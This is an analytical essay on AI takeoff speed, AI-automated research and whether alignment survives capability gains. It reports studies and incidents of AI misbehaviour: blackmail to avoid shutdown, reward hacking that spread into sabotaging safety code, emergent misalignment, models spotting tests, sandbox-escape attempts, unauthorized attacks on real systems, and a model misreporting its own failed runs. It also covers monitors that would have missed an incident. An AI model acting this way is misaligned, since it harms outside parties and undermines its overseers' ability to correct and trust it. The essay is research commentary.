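Byrnes divides progress into three parts, which he calls generation (producing ideas and passing them on), selection (keeping the sound ones) and open-ended accumulation (building on those). He objects that Pope explains mainly one of them, and this objection applies to AIs as well as to early humans.

Biological evolution, science and technology have all three. An AI that only generates ideas can keep up with human knowledge and add to it when people choose among its suggestions. Without them, it may produce a lot of nonsense. Byrnes thinks an AI with all three could go arbitrarily far beyond what people know, as modern knowledge has gone far beyond that of ancient Egypt.

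Byrnes divides selection into two kinds. People can test an idea against new evidence, or they can use what he calls discernment, judging whether the idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what they already know. Natural selection uses only tests. Mathematicians built nearly all of modern mathematics through discernment alone, without computer proof checkers. Discernment also improves with practice, even without an answer key, since people who think about mathematics for years get better at sensing which ideas will work.

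Pope mentioned in his reply that the judge might improve along with the model, but he expected the two to run out of useful feedback in most fields. Byrnes thinks people have shown that this need not happen.

Discernment also affects how much an AI could learn from each experiment. Byrnes read Pope as treating new data as the bottleneck, so that counting an AI's experiments would measure how far it had gone beyond human knowledge. He called this "complete nonsense" because in any field, some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, since they know which experiments to run and what the results mean. Often the data are already published but nobody has analyzed them well, which he says happens all the time in his own work on the brain.

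Byrnes imagined a cynic answering that the fields without clear tests, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. He thought this had some truth to it but was far too strong. The cynic's point does show that discernment alone has limits. If human experts with good judgment make slow progress in a field, an AI with equally good judgment might also be slow, although it could think for much longer.

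In January 2025, Byrnes thought public AI models did not have all three abilities together to any significant degree. They could often tell whether an idea made sense, but that judgment did not permanently change what they knew. By contrast, a person who notices a mistake can drop the false belief for good, and a healthy scientific field leaves its errors out of the next textbook. Byrnes expected later AIs to gain all three abilities, perhaps over a couple of years rather than in a single training run. Pope and Byrnes therefore both predict rapid progress in fields where results can be checked, and differ mainly on whether good judgment will spread beyond those fields.

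### How far checkable training spreads

Developers now use a version of Pope's procedure on a large scale, in reinforcement learning on problems with known answers or automatic tests. Byrnes said that OpenAI's o1 model, an early result, had improved on new science and mathematics problems, but he had heard that it was slightly worse at poetry than before.

Mathematics shows how far the procedure can go. Byrnes wrote that no AI had yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own, but AIs have since proved several. This fits Pope's view that mathematics is unusually favorable, but it also gives Byrnes some support. A proof checker can confirm a finished proof, but it can't identify which half-formed ideas are worth pursuing. An AI that finds a long and original proof probably has some ability to do that, even if it learned it from problems with definite answers.

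Progress has been uneven even among fields where results can be checked. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable's 167. These differences of a few points between strong systems are not the sudden general mastery that Soares describes.

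ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case for Pope. This test puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must work out what to do. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup by November.

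Scores on a single test tend to rise steeply in the middle even when ability improves steadily, so this apparent jump doesn't show that the underlying ability leaped. If the odds of success had grown by the same factor every month from a starting score of 1%, the score would have been about 16% after four months and 79% after eight. Still, the rise shows that a gap between people and machines can close within months, which favors Mowshowitz's view of how much warning people will get.

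The setup around a model also matters. ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The gain of about 30 points came from changing how the test used the model, not from training it further. One of Pope's critics had warned of such gains in 2023. But nothing in this case suggests a reserve like the one Pope thinks culture released.

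### Judgment in research

Models do much worse on tasks where nobody can supply an answer key. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asked models to design new tests of AI for its own researchers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's employees found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a test requires something quite close to Byrnes's idea of discernment, because a researcher has to sense which question is worth asking before any result exists.

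Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave models its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the models' work by the standards they would apply to an employee. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

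A researcher who publishes this mistake adds an error to shared knowledge. An AI that made the mistake and trained on its own reports would add the error to its own knowledge. Pope predicts this failure in fields without a reliable judge, and Byrnes expects it from a system that can generate ideas but cannot yet select among them.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. In research tasks, models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious defect if models are supposed to judge what the next model learns.

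If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, while OpenAI's did not change. That is a large gain for one company on work that is hard to check automatically, and it is some evidence against the idea that judgment has stalled. But we can't tell from Hong's results whether the gain came from better judgment or from better work on the more clearly defined parts of each task.

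Weak judgment is therefore compatible with both accounts. Pope expects it to last wherever feedback is poor, while Byrnes expects some future method to overcome it in every field, because human brains do. If AIs steadily improved at tasks like METR's test design without a matching supply of graded examples, that would be good evidence for Byrnes.

### The length of tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

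They found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little more than threefold growth a year. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* had already reported growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly raise the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

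The record looks like a steady trend that became steeper once. This fits Pope's expectation that more compute and better methods produce continuous gains. But a steady trend at this pace can still overtake people quickly. If it continued, 27 hours would become 270 hours (about seven working weeks) in one year and 2,700 hours (more than most people work in a year) in two.

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, shows how easily people can mistake noise for a jump. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, she predicted about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. She noted that the plausible range for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours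 is close to her original prediction, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

Statisticians have questioned whether equal multiples on this scale represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that, between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AIs than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A burst of progress through this easier range could look like a leap on METR's chart. By the same reasoning, models that kept doubling their horizons after 30 minutes were improving faster than before.

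The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual differences between people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, the true value of a horizon reported as 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

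Data from work inside AI companies give a much lower estimate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style projections with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own employees' use of AI, requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50%. For the best models at the start of September, the projection was 26.7 hours, which he put at 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). When he compared the same models, the projections were 33 and 41 times the companies' figures.

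Part of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete as written. If 15% of requests lack necessary information, an AI has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's results are much better when less reliability is required. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported from the company's November data that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Success apparently falls slowly as real tasks get longer, so the company's agents are useful on long tasks but unreliable even on short ones.

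Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. This supports a gradual takeoff in which people keep correcting the AIs' work, as Ngo predicted in 2021. The finding is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which had not released comparable data.

### AIs in AI research

Pope's first route to a fast takeoff has clearly begun, though companies disagree about how far it has gone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an automated "research intern". This system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. In Byrnes's terms, the AIs do much of the generation, and people do most of the important selection.

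In Udinmwen's figures, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a trained model. Agents this uneven would speed up some steps and leave others as bottlenecks, which makes a sudden acceleration less likely while the bottlenecks remain.

METR found a larger effect at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further increase. Mowshowitz said a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

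A doubled pace is well short of the speedup Pope attributes to human culture, which he estimates moved 100,000 times faster than genes, or almost 17 doublings. A doubled pace also doesn't imply that AIs already contribute more than people, so the kink Pope expects could still be ahead. If AI caused all of the increase, by simple division its share of current progress would be half. If it caused just over half of the increase, its share would be a little over a quarter.

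Outsiders cannot check much of the case. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public part is also ambiguous about whether progress jumped or accelerated. Mowshowitz wrote that, from released models alone, one could argue for a single step up with Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change in pace, but he thought unreleased models ruled that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) agreed that a jump alone did not fit but found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fit quite well. If that is right, the curve could partly support each side.

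Google DeepMind's statements give some support to both sides. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The October report supports Pope's expectation of gradual change. Kavukcuoglu's remark fits Mowshowitz's expectation better, but he gave no rate to compare with METR's estimate.

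### Whether the loop feeds itself

A faster pace now does not imply that progress will keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that METR's findings made him much more confident that AIs will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then speed up until it reaches superintelligence.

He broke the feedback loop into three links. More capable AIs supply more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AIs. He thought the link from capability to labor was much stronger than he had expected. The link from labor to total effort was less certain, because researchers also need compute for experiments. A doubled pace means compute was not yet a tight limit, but shortages could still appear later. He also thought research effort had produced somewhat more progress than he had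 expected, partly because reinforcement learning made gains easier.

Suppose each unit of improvement leads, through all the stages of the loop, to *r* units of further improvement. If *r* is 0.8, an initial gain levels off at five times its size, because 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5. If *r* is 1.1, every round is larger than the last, and the tenth round after the first is about 2.6 times as large as the first. A small change in one stage can therefore determine whether progress levels off or accelerates, even if every stage improves smoothly. Capabilities could rise sharply this way without the kind of stored-up learning Pope describes.

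Pope's argument about the missing reserve does not address this possibility, and he never claimed it did. He expected such a loop to be less abrupt than human culture, and the evidence through November 2026 is consistent with that. But nobody has yet measured *r* well enough to say whether it is above or below 1.

### Learning that lasts

Byrnes's requirement that learning accumulate remains the hardest to test. METR and Epoch AI mostly measure how well a finished model does on separate tasks, not what it would learn from a month on the job. An employee who misread an experiment in the first week would ideally remember the correction in the fourth. A model whose weights don't change can keep notes, but it has to reread them each time, and they may include mistaken conclusions.

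Much of the accumulation now happens in the companies. Researchers collect the code, data and results that AIs produce, throw out what they think is wrong, and train the next model on the rest. The combined system of people and AIs therefore has all three of Byrnes's ingredients, which helps explain why it improves quickly but without an obvious break. If AIs become good enough at selection for companies to leave people out of that step, the process could continue without anyone stopping to read the results. Byrnes expects that change to cause the transition he describes, and it would happen inside a company's research process, where outsiders would have trouble seeing it.

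## Whether alignment survives gains in capability

A company that left people out of its research process would rely on whatever alignment its systems already had. Pope expects alignment to hold across the kinds of advance he can foresee, while Mowshowitz expects any large enough advance to break it.

### Eighty-eight pairs

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope asks what would happen to alignment if AIs took over capabilities research. He supposes that they would do what human researchers do, only faster, so he looks at whether human advances have broken existing alignment techniques. He lists eight techniques and eleven recent advances, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs.

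One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kinds they prefer. If a company develops its RLHF methods on models that follow an early rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, then adopts a better rule, Pope expects the methods to transfer well. He expects more trouble from RETRO, a design in which the model looks up passages in a database as it writes. The old RLHF settings might not suit it, and anyone analyzing its behavior would also have to account for the retrieved passages. He regards these as ordinary engineering problems. He adds that the researchers behind these advances made almost no effort to stay compatible with alignment methods, so developers who tried could reduce such problems further.

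He makes an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. Different kinds of network need different tools, so a new design could make the old tools useless. This is one reason he is skeptical of interpretability as a way to align AI, though he values what it reveals about training.

The 88 pairs are a forecast, and Pope did not run 88 experiments. He does propose running them, by picking a technique and an advance at random and measuring whether one weakens the other. Suppose someone did this and found no catastrophes. If each pair had an independent chance *p* of catastrophic interference, the chance of a clean record would be

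(1 − *p*)⁸⁸

which falls below 5% once *p* is above about 3.4%. But the pairs are not independent, because each advance appears in eight of them. With only eleven independent trials, the chance of a clean record stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 24%. Even a perfect result would therefore be compatible with nearly one advance in four being disastrous.

The calculation also assumes that future advances will resemble past ones, which several readers doubted. One thought the listed advances were relatively small and worried more about large ones, especially if many AIs were inventing new designs and training methods at once. Another distinguished between changes in how developers build a model and new abilities that appear in it, such as translating between English and French. RLHF had kept working as many such abilities appeared. But according to the argument from evolution, a cluster of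 abilities will arrive close together and have a much larger combined effect.

Mowshowitz counted the record as slightly good news, since it could have been bad. But he expected alignment to fail at higher capability, so success at present levels is weak evidence about his prediction. He described current alignment as porous and imprecise, and acceptable only while systems cannot do much harm through the gaps. He thought that expecting experiments on today's systems to show what will work on dangerously general ones assumes the conclusion.

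Pope replied that he had made a narrower claim, that AI-run research would not in itself cause misalignment, though something else might. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but asked why Pope had analyzed all these interactions if he did not expect future techniques to hold up too. The question is fair, because Pope does project the trend forward. His argument therefore depends on how closely the research AIs will do resembles the research people have done.

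Another commenter told Mowshowitz that almost all the evidence contradicted him, because more capable models are generally easier to work with and the same techniques usually work better on them. Someone replied that this would no longer be true of a system that was deceiving its developers.

### Data that AIs choose

Pope thinks the other route to a fast takeoff, in which AIs repeatedly refine their own training data, is riskier. Most current models get their values and goals mainly from data. Replacing the algorithm that adjusts the weights would probably not make a language model more or less kind, but changing its training data could. Over many rounds, this feedback loop might move an AI away from values people would recognize.

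He still thinks developers can manage the risk. Training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations. Models already learn from hugely varied internet text, and if any given part were likely to break alignment, current techniques would not work. He is less sure about indirect effects that build up when models learn from other models' outputs.

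His point about internet text is reassuring when nobody has selected the data with a consistent bias. If each round moved a model's values one unit in a random direction, 100 rounds would move them about 10 units (the square root of 100), compared with 100 units if every round moved them in the same direction.

Later research gives some support to his worry about indirect effects. Summarizing work by the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, Qureshi explains that a student model trained on a misaligned model's outputs may pick up unwanted traits even after the visibly bad outputs are removed. The traits could survive in subtler patterns, or appear in one student model and not in another. In one experiment, a model that favored owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model with the same starting weights came to favor owls after training on those lists.

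### Judging and doing

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued the reverse of the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he starts from a remark in a paper on RLHF that the reward model, which scores answers, usually generalizes better than the model that produces them. He thinks values more broadly generalize well for a similar reason, because people can judge outcomes they could never bring about. Byrnes, summarizing the argument, said that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but certainly has an opinion about making one. If developers can give an AI preferences at all, those preferences may already cover things nobody yet knows how to do.

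Some of Millidge's evidence comes from practice. A reward model is often a small addition to a large language model, sometimes only a single layer, and developers rarely need much effort to train it. Language models also seem to judge ethical questions about as well as people do, because their training data contains so much human discussion of values.

He also argues from theory that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633 with one multiplication, but a person who knows only the product might have to try 24 primes to find a factor. He adds that uncertainty is easier to handle when judging outcomes than when trying to achieve them. An AI that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and leave it alone, whereas an AI trying to achieve something has to deal with its uncertainty in precisely the right way.

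Millidge's remaining evidence is about people. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. Adults often fail because they don't know what they want or can't achieve it, but he thinks they rarely mistake a bad situation for a good one.

The small size of reward models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the large model underneath has already done most of the processing needed to interpret the answer. It does suggest that networks represent human values in a form that is easy to read off. But a system can evaluate actions well without acting on those evaluations, which is why Soares discounts moral knowledge. Millidge admits that he does not fully understand how to instill values in the parts of an AI that act from trained habit instead of explicit planning.

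He also warns that a system may find flaws in its reward model if it optimizes hard against it, especially when the system is much more capable than the judge. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022. When they generated many answers and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, the true quality was roughly

*d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far this selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance, although the reward model's own score keeps rising. The preferences that developers can read off a model may therefore be accurate for ordinary answers and wrong for the extreme ones a stronger system would find.

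### Ev's surprise

Byrnes challenges Millidge's optimism with an imaginary demigod, Ev, who designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them brains that learn and sensible innate drives. Injuries hurt, sweet food is pleasant when they are hungry, and they enjoy looking out from great heights, where they can see food and danger. Ev tries the design on groups of people in Africa, makes some adjustments and leaves.

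When she comes back in 2025, some people care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky. Others take drugs to change the appetite or attention she gave them. People now sit indoors and explore a video game's landscape to satisfy their drive to enjoy a view. Byrnes notices that many new pleasures satisfy the drives more directly than the old ones did. He thinks culture tends to drift toward wireheading, or stimulating one's own reward system directly. He worries that AI companions could do to people's social drives what ice cream did to their taste for sugar.

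He considers this a better analogy than evolution because Ev, like an AI developer, designs the learning algorithm and its rewards. Even with this control, which evolution lacked, she ends up surprised.

The surprise comes from a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system faces and those it was trained or tested under. Ev has seen such shifts before, when the climate cooled or a new species arrived. Humans caused this one themselves, because each invention gave them options Ev had never tested. As in Soares's argument, contact with the world kept correcting their false beliefs but not their desires.

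The story is an interpretation of human history and adds no new evidence. Byrnes also refuses to say whether Ev should be pleased. If people replaced their DNA with some other molecule, she might not mind or might be horrified, depending on her goals, which he never specifies. Her surprise therefore shows that careful testing can fail to predict behavior, but not that the result will be bad.

Developers also have better tools than Ev does. She never found a way to make people want genetic fitness for its own sake. One commenter contrasted the few crude drives she gave people with a language model's training data, which includes millions of accounts of how people felt, court decisions, works of philosophy, and written rules for how an AI should behave. Byrnes hopes developers will do better than Ev, but he expects some of them to be careless. He also thinks it will be hard to predict what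 an AI will want once it has options that nobody has imagined.

The same commenter expected capabilities to grow gradually enough for developers to correct each model before building the next. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the compute needed for training grows as the twentieth power of the accuracy developers want, so halving a model's error would take about a million times as much. Byrnes answered that he meant a different kind of progress, the kind that took people from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them larger brains or new training data. He thought observing models that cannot yet improve themselves in this way could not settle how their motives would hold up once they could.

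The tenfold yearly growth in METR's time horizons also shows that steep compute costs have not kept progress slow. The commenter had acknowledged that big algorithmic improvements could speed it up. His main hope is that developers will learn something from each generation. That doesn't require slow progress, but developers do need enough time to find and fix what went wrong.

### How closely people watch

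Ev was away for 100,000 years, and Byrnes agrees that closer supervision would make a large difference. If people review each new idea before an AI builds on it, they can form preferences about new options as those options appear, and Millidge's argument applies almost in full. If an AI works alone through thousands of discoveries, its original preferences have to cover situations that nobody considered when training it. The two slogans about what generalizes further are partly predictions about AIs under different levels of supervision.

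People now supervise AI closely in much of their work with it. Google DeepMind, for example, reported that 88% of its code changes still needed a person. Byrnes doubts that this will last, because he expects someone to build AIs that can go through the whole process of discovery alone. He also considers plans to use AIs to speed up alignment research tenfold circular. He thinks supervised tools might make researchers 50% more productive, but that a tenfold gain would require the kind of autonomous system that the research is supposed to make it possible to align.

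An AI might also work alone but apply its inventiveness only to the task it was given, such as designing a protein. Byrnes is unsure whether developers can stop it from being just as inventive in satisfying its own drives. In a 2023 discussion with Holden Karnofsky, Soares argued that open-ended discovery requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider what it wants. Karnofsky disagreed, and Byrnes considers the question open.

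Byrnes also thinks obedience would not be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses that he believes creates risks far greater than its benefits. An AI that followed their preferences would help with the research. An AI that talked them out of it would need some other source of good judgment, and Millidge's argument, which relies on human preferences, doesn't include one. Byrnes mentions the alternative of giving AIs humanlike social and moral drives and accepting whatever they come to want, much as people leave the future to the next generation. He calls this a cop-out but takes it seriously.

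The amount of AI work to supervise is already enormous. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. To look for others, the company searched about 481 million transcripts of AI activity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. An earlier, narrower search had missed an incident from January, which the company found only in August. A person who read one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts and about 4,000 years to read them all. People can set the rules for this supervision and study the worst cases, but AIs have to do most of the reading.

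### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Since 2025, researchers have tested how far the effects of training spread. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming. In some, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data explained that the flawed code was for a security class. The model had apparently learned something about how to treat users, as well as how to write bad code.

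Another group, led by Monte MacDiarmid at Anthropic, studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. They let a model learn to cheat on real coding exercises from the company's training. It later tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials, without having been trained to. Telling the model during training that such cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the wider misbehavior.

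These results count against the hope that a small flaw in training will stay small, and against the idea that training gives a model only narrow habits. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues asked whether good behavior could spread in the same way. They trained two OpenAI models with the same compute, one on the company's standard data and the other with 5% of that data replaced by conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction.

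They then compared the two models on 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behavior. The second model did better on 44, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant. In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were all about health, yet the model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code. The training also made models more resistant to later attempts to train them to misbehave.

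This is some of the best evidence for Millidge's view that values carry over to new situations, but two other findings limit it. Across a range of OpenAI models, a model's score on one alignment test barely predicted its score on another, with an average correlation of about 0.11, so alignment is not a single quality that a model either has or lacks. And while Jagadeesh and colleagues found steady improvement from one generation to the next, openness to correction, which Soares and Yudkowsky expected to be the hardest trait to instill, remained a relative weakness.

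### Teaching reasons

Anthropic studied the same question because its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced most of the problem to safety training that was good enough for a chatbot but did not carry over to an agent. Nearly all the training examples were ordinary conversations, while in the dilemmas the model worked as an agent that could read email and use tools.

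This is close to one of the failures that Pope predicted would not happen. RLHF and a new capability, tool use, interfered with each other, and the resulting behavior was serious, though it appeared only in tests. But Pope had also predicted that ordinary engineering could repair such problems, and it largely repaired this one on these tests.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated examples that resembled the tests and showed an AI declining to do something unethical. Its average rate of misbehavior on three kinds of dilemma fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of such examples, with about 85 million tokens (pieces of text), reduced it to about 1%.

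Another set of data worked just as well with only 3 million tokens, although it looked much less like the tests. In these conversations, a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to follow the company's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%, almost as high as before. The content of the examples evidently mattered more than how closely they resembled the tests.

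In a separate experiment, the team trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, which together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through further reinforcement learning. This supports Pope's expectation that a later stage of training need not undo an earlier one, though the reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, not new capabilities.

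A related experiment suggests why examples alone may not be enough. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both the same alignment training, and the models ended up with different values. The shared examples, like the red keys in the games, fit more than one set of values, and the earlier documents influenced which set each model learned.

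Good scores can also be misleading. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the tests, its blackmail rate was near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the leader of an interpretability team, Sonnet 4.5 had also become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. A near-zero score can therefore mean that a model is aligned, that it has learned what one kind of test looks like, or both.

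Anthropic's researchers differ in how encouraging they find the overall record. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had reported the same problem with their first remedy, so the two accounts are compatible. Some training generalizes well, but developers often have to try several kinds before they find one that does.

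Lindsey's update is also relevant to Pope's exception. Lindsey's team stopped focusing on fully explaining how networks work, which had proved difficult, and turned to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Pope was right to expect trouble with such methods, although he worried mainly about changes in network design. But the team is making progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

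### The cybersecurity incidents

The incidents that Anthropic assessed in September show how alignment training held up outside the laboratory. They happened during tests of hacking ability, which ran without the safeguards on the company's released models. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. It was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave it access, and it attacked real systems.

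Anthropic found that the models repeatedly showed biased reasoning, dismissing signs that they were on the real internet, and pursued their tasks recklessly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

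Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. In replays, it took some action against the company about 69% of the time, and about 67% when researchers added evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a direct message forbidding access cut it to zero. The model usually held back when told it lacked permission, but it did little to check whether it had any.

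In all four cases, the models were trying to complete their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no sign of other goals or attempts to hide what they had done. By contrast, OpenMind's system in Soares's story deceived its operators to avoid shutdown. Still, Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its monitors, designed to detect sabotage and reckless actions, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident too, though other safeguards would have caught it. The setup error also does not explain all of the behavior, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

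To compare models, Anthropic built simulated versions of these situations. In one, a model could complete a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted limits. In another, it could finish a programming task only by testing or escaping its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
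| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight models, did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests, which suggests that greater capability does not by itself make these failures more common. But its 33% in the hacking exercise is still higher than the rates for most of the older models, so the table does not show steady improvement. The absolute figures are uncertain because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior. When the newest models caused severe harm in these tests, they had always first concluded, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

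### Capability and training

Successive models differ in both capability and training, so either could cause a change in behavior. The clearest experiments hold one of them fixed. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic tried giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it only for accepting failure. It left these exercises out of the final version, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Employees also found the version without them more usable, and that version scored only slightly worse on alignment tests.

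The company now calls this a mistake. Researchers resumed training from a midway point with more exercises of this kind. The average severity of biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 in the released Mythos 5. Both versions started from the same weights, so the gap came from later training. A test based on another company's cybersecurity incident gave a similar result. None of the eight models in the table carried out the simulated attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed rewards did so in 38% of runs.

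Ordinary training probably contributed to these failures, although Anthropic did not find the root cause of the biased reasoning. Adding alignment exercises still reduced the biased reasoning, which supports Pope's view that alignment depends on data and methods that people control. The episode also supports Mowshowitz's reply that developers will keep changing both, since a choice that looked reasonable made a powerful model worse and the tests did not show how much worse.

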